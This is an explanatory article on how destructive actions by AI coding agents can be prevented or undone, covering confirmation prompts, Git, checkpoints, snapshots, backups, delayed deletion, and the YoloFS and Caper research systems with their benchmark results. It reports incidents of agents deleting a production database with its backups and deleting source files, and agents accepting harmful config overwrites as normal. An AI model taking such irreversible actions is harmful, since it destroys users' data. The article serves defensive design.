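The simplest policy is to require confirmation for every deletion. Its one advantage over the decision rule is that it doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate of p. Under the decision rule, an agent that mistakes `session.db` for rubbish will put p near zero and delete the file without asking. With L at 500 minutes and q at half a minute, the agent should delete without asking only if p is below one in a thousand. Few agents have a record that would show whether their estimates are that accurate.

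Asking users to confirm only deletions would also tire them less than asking them to confirm everything. Much of the fatigue in the figures above comes from routine commands that destroy nothing, so users might read a prompt that appears twice a day more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of a session.

Agents constantly delete things as they work, such as test files they created and the contents of build folders, so a policy of asking before every deletion would soon produce dozens of prompts a day. It would also miss overwriting. If each prompt shows only a command, even an attentive user may approve the wrong one.

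A narrower requirement keeps most of the advantage. The agent may delete temporary files it created in the current session, and files a program can easily rebuild, without asking. For any other permanent deletion, the harness requires the user to confirm once, after seeing a list of each file's full path and what the agent found out about it. This applies even when the agent is sure, so if it wrongly decides that `session.db` is safe to delete, the user still sees the file listed with a note that a program has it open. The harness should check for this itself, because an agent that misjudged the file may also have failed to check.

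The same approach could apply to overwriting files that have no other copy. It works best when the list is short and the user knows the files, and a clean-up of 40,000 files that other people created meets neither condition. Grouping the files makes such a list readable, but it also hides any file that doesn't belong in its group.

For systems that a whole business depends on, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. The reviewer needs to know the system and have time to look. At PocketOS, a developer would have found it hard to approve the deletion out of habit if the prompt had shown that it would delete the live database and its backups. If the prompt had shown only a `volumeDelete` request with a string of digits, a tired developer might well have clicked yes.

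## Can a wrong deletion be undone?

A tired developer who approves the wrong deletion hasn't necessarily lost the data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, set three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent changed:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever undoes the change can write that state back without anyone else's help.
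- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

PocketOS got its database back without meeting all three, since only Railway could restore the copy and the loss had already affected car rental customers.

### The trash and Git

The trash is the weakest protection. Since `rm` bypasses it, somebody has to tell the agent to use another command, such as `gio trash` on many Linux desktops. The user can then get `report.bak` back with a few clicks until someone empties the trash. If the agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it, the old contents never reach the trash. Files in the trash still take up space, so an agent asked to free disk space has a reason to empty it, which would also delete anything the user put there.

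A Git commit lasts longer. In *Source file deletion*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user found three source files missing after asking the agent to look something up in a database. The user had already committed them, so they were easy to recover. The agent could run some terminal commands without asking, but `rm` wasn't one of them. In reply, Cursor suggested also blocking `git restore`, `git clean -f`, `git reset --hard` and similar commands, which can wipe working files too.

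Git can't restore `.env`, `session.db` or `report.bak` because it never stored them, nor can it restore anything outside the project. Zhong and colleagues considered extending it to all the files an agent can reach, but judged that too resource-intensive because Git has to scan whole folders for changes and store separate copies. In one task in *Returning to Development States* (2026), an agent's progress was stored in a database outside Git. New agents succeeded in four of five attempts when they continued from a snapshot of the whole machine, but failed all five when only the source code was restored.

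Undoing a commit can also remove the wrong person's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit and another contributor make one after it, then ran the usual command for going back one commit. The command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, though.

### Checkpoints kept by the harness

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts, and the user can rewind to it. According to Anthropic, checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's own editing tools, so rewinding can't bring back files deleted by a shell command such as `rm -r tmp build/cache`. Rewinding usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents either.

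Some harnesses save more. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves the project's files whenever it changes a file or runs a command. The copies go in a shadow repository, a Git history separate from the project's own. That would save `.env` only if the shadow repository doesn't skip it. Gemini CLI also has a shadow repository, but Google's *Checkpointing* says the feature is off by default.

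Hermes Agent can save a snapshot before destructive operations. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that this feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the copies take up space. But snapshots can be worth keeping even if they are rarely used, and users who have never needed a rollback are unlikely to turn the feature on before they first need it.

Cline tells users that checkpoints reduce the cost of a mistake to "nearly zero", so they can let the agent work fast instead of reviewing each change. That may be true for project files. But if the agent can also access a home folder or a live database, a user who stops reviewing changes loses a check on data that the checkpoints don't cover.

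### File-system snapshots

A file-system snapshot records the state of a disk, or part of one, at a given moment. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take one quickly because they keep the old data in place and write changes elsewhere. A snapshot of the example folder would include all six items, whichever program later deleted them. Users whose disks have another format would have to move their data first. Snapshots normally stay on the same disk, so they are lost if it fails.

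Rolling back a whole disk also undoes changes the agent didn't make. If an agent deletes `report.bak` at noon and the user restores the morning's snapshot at three, the user loses all the other work they did since that snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested a small version of this problem, in which somebody edits a text file after the agent does. Restoring the whole file to its earlier state erased the later edit in all eight cases.

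They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. After a simple deletion, the user can usually copy the missing file from the snapshot without merging anything or changing the rest of the disk.

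### Backups that the same deletion can reach

A backup on another machine or drive survives many accidents that destroy a snapshot, but only if the deletion can't reach it. In the PocketOS case, according to Crane's account as retold in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so one request deleted the database and cut off Crane's access to every recent copy.

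A backup stored on the same volume as the data lets the user restore yesterday's version if, for example, a faulty program empties a table. It doesn't help when somebody deletes the volume. The disaster backups that saved PocketOS were stored elsewhere, and the agent couldn't delete them with its token.

Before relying on a backup, a user can therefore ask whether the agent could delete it with the access it already has. If a backup drive stays plugged in, a command running under the user's account may be able to delete its files like those in any other folder. Synchronised folders have a similar weakness because they copy deletions as well as files. That is how Davidov's photographs disappeared from both iCloud and the computer.

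Railway also offers point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a widely used database program. The database continuously sends its log of changes to separate storage, and the user can restore the database to any moment the log covers. This helps when damage happens between two backups, but the user must have switched the feature on beforehand.

### Deletions that wait

With delayed deletion, a service hides or marks the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. This delay is particularly useful against an agent's mistakes because nobody has to remember to make a copy.

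Another Railway customer had the same problem eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was permanent and that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

Railway has extended that delay to requests from programs, and according to Abdelwahab, it now delays deletion of the backups too. By August, it was emailing customers a link to cancel the deletion. Railway's *Backups*, in a copy from November 2026, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so customers shouldn't treat those backups as protection against losing the volume. Similarly, Snowflake, a cloud data company, now takes a snapshot before deleting certain storage volumes and removes the snapshot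 later, according to its *Snowpark Container Services job service*.

The delay can confuse people and programs that check whether a deletion worked. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer called meirelon reported a fault after repeating the delete commands and still seeing the deleted volumes in the list. An agent might do the same, or look for a stronger command. A reply from the service such as "scheduled for deletion on Friday" would reduce that risk.

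Delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't protect against deletions inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost a group of database tables and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Someone replied on the forum that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of deletion. Railway's systems handle a command that removes tables as ordinary database work.

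### How YoloFS delays every change

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, applies a similar delay to files on the user's own computer. With the example folder, a clean-up would go like this:

1. The user starts the agent. Its commands run on top of YoloFS, where the files look the same as usual.
2. The agent runs `rm -r tmp build/cache`. YoloFS records that these folders are gone and hides them from the agent, but leaves the real ones on the disk. If the agent edits a file instead, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the edits to the copy. Holding changes apart from the real files in this way is called staging.
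3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files it created, changed or deleted. Here the list includes `tmp/session.db`.
4. If the agent notices the mistake, it can return to the previous snapshot and delete only the leftover upload and the cache. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, in case going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

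The program that uses `session.db` runs outside YoloFS, so it can keep using the real database while the agent works. But if the user edits a file while the agent works on a staged copy, accepting the agent's version could overwrite the user's edit. Zhong and colleagues leave it to other systems to handle conflicts between changes made by several agents.

Staging can't undo a read. Once an agent has read a password, restoring a snapshot doesn't remove it from the agent's prompt or from anything the agent has sent. YoloFS therefore asks the user for permission before sensitive accesses. By default, it lets the agent work freely in the project but asks before allowing access to the rest of the user's home folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies access.

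The question names a path, such as the file that holds the user's login key, instead of a command. A person can judge whether an agent needs that file without working out what a script does. Answers about paths are also easier to reuse than answers about commands. In the researchers' tests, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters, and permission to repeat one of those exactly is of little use because the same command will probably never recur.

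A path doesn't show what will change, though. "Write to `.env`?" could mean adding one setting or replacing every password in the file. The user can tell which only by reviewing the staged result.

YoloFS added little delay in the researchers' tests. A long job on the Linux kernel's code ran about as fast as on an ordinary file system, except that putting more than 100,000 files in place at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds. But it runs only on Linux, so it couldn't have helped Tassos on Windows or Davidov on a Mac.

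### What the agent noticed, and what it accepted

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs, such as checking code for errors or installing a program, that each used a tool that also did hidden damage. The tools were either short, readable scripts or compiled programs whose source code wasn't available. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the compiled program and asked the user before running it.

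With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for destructive changes. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code had deleted two files, which the agent called unusual for such a tool. In another, a clean-up script had also deleted the README (the project's introductory document) and files ending in `.bak`.

The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks. In the install task, a setup script overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with default settings for a live system. The agent concluded the new contents looked "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the config-fix task, a compiled program changed two configuration files, and the agent read both and decided the changes were normal corrections. In the third task, a script copied a program's source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent took this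 as a normal part of publishing the program.

In the install and config-fix tasks, the agent knew which files had changed and had looked at their contents, but it didn't know whether the user needed the old settings. A code checker shouldn't delete files, so when one did, the agent could recognise the damage from the tool's purpose alone. Installers, however, often write configuration files, so to recognise the harm, the agent would have needed to know that the user had chosen the old database address or had no other copy of the passwords.

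A list of effects therefore solves only part of the problem with "delete the temporary files". It shows the agent which files it deleted, but not which files the user wanted deleted. For configuration files, the harness could flag any setting that disappears from a file Git doesn't track, even if the agent classifies the change as normal.

The harmful changes in those three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Zhong and colleagues therefore count them as correctable, but they didn't test whether real people would notice the changes. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a reviewer would have had little to read. An installation in a real project might change thousands of files, with `.env` among them. The researchers also tested their own system on tasks they designed, although the small projects should have made the danger easier to spot for agents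 without YoloFS too.

Each of the researchers' 112 routine tasks required one file operation, such as copying or deleting. The table compares YoloFS with four agents that ran without it.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code interrupted the user. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely with an ordinary sandbox, so YoloFS mainly adds the ability to inspect and reverse changes. The comparison also used a version of Claude Code from before automatic review became the usual starting mode.

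### A separate judge before the changes take effect

In YoloFS, the agent that ran the command is also the first to judge the result. Caper, the system from Wu and colleagues, has a separate model judge the result before the agent sees any output.

Wu and colleagues tested both systems on their 102 tasks with hidden harm, which they developed from the YoloFS tasks. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of programming requests that can lead to harm such as lost data or a leaked password. Some SABER tasks include instructions planted by an attacker.

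| System | Hidden harm: harmful outcome | Hidden harm: completed safely | SABER: harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | 19.7% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | 21.2% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 6.7% |

With YoloFS, the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks (65%), not far from the eight out of 11 (73%) that Zhong and colleagues found with a different model. It reversed nothing in the other 36 tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. The 35.3% depends on what the agent chose to undo, so a user who carefully reviewed the changes before accepting them should be able to lower it.

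A separate judge helps because it didn't propose the command and can explain to the agent what went wrong. In one task, a command meant to update a database also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed.

Caper might do less well on a task like the install task. In the hidden-harm tasks, a tool that overwrote a file left an obvious placeholder such as "removed". Plausible default settings are harder to recognise as damage, and a separate model might not detect that the user needed the old ones. Wu and colleagues were also testing their own system, and they ran each task only once.

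Saving a snapshot after every tool call no longer has to slow an agent down much. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that does this and adds about 1% to the running time of administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots. But few researchers have worked on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

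### What a restored copy can't repair

A user can restore `.env` after an agent sends its contents to a stranger, but the stranger still has the passwords, so the user has to change them. Wu and colleagues say YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval on SABER because restoring files can't undo such leaks, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, an agent that emails the wrong customer can only send a correction.

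Restoring files on the user's computer doesn't reverse changes on a remote system. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts a rented server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files doesn't shut the server down, so the system has to send the provider a second request to do that. Some actions have no request that undoes them, as was the case with the PocketOS deletion before Railway changed its interface.

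Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can use to work with other programs and services. Of these, 203 change something, and they labelled 115 of those irreversible. This count is rough because they drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi's ratings in a later review of a sample matched the catalogue only about half the time.

Most copies also expire:

| Copy | How long it lasts |
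|---|---|
| Volume in Railway's delayed deletion | 48 hours |
| Railway's daily backup | 6 days |
| Railway's weekly backup | 27 days |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | About 30 days after the session last saved one |
| File deleted from iCloud Drive | 30 days |
| Railway's monthly backup | 89 days |
| Git commit | As long as the project keeps its history |

If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks at the system until Monday, the 48 hours have already passed. With daily backups alone, someone who notices a lost database table after a week is also too late. `report.bak` is at even greater risk because its owner hasn't opened it for a year and may not look for it for another. By then, every copy listed in the table except a Git commit would have expired, and this file was never committed to Git.

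### The example folder with a way back

Suppose an agent uses shell commands to delete all four files the user wanted to keep, and the user notices the same afternoon:

| File | Git | Claude Code's checkpoints | Last night's backup on another machine | YoloFS, before the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp/session.db` | No | No | Yesterday's data, if the copy is usable | Yes |
| `settings.tmp.yaml` | Last committed version | No | Yesterday's version | Yes |
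| `.env` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `report.bak` | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The database is the hardest to restore in full because it keeps changing. A backup program that copies it while another program is writing to it may produce a file that won't open, and even a good copy lacks data added since it was made. If a program running on Linux still has the deleted database open, someone who knows how can copy the file out of `/proc`, a folder that gives access to programs' open files, so the user should leave that program running until someone has tried this.

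With a tested backup, the user can restore a deleted `.env` in a few minutes instead of spending a day replacing passwords. That lowers L in the decision rule, so the agent can move the old upload to the trash without asking. It should still ask about `report.bak`, because the user may not miss the report until the last backup that includes it has expired.
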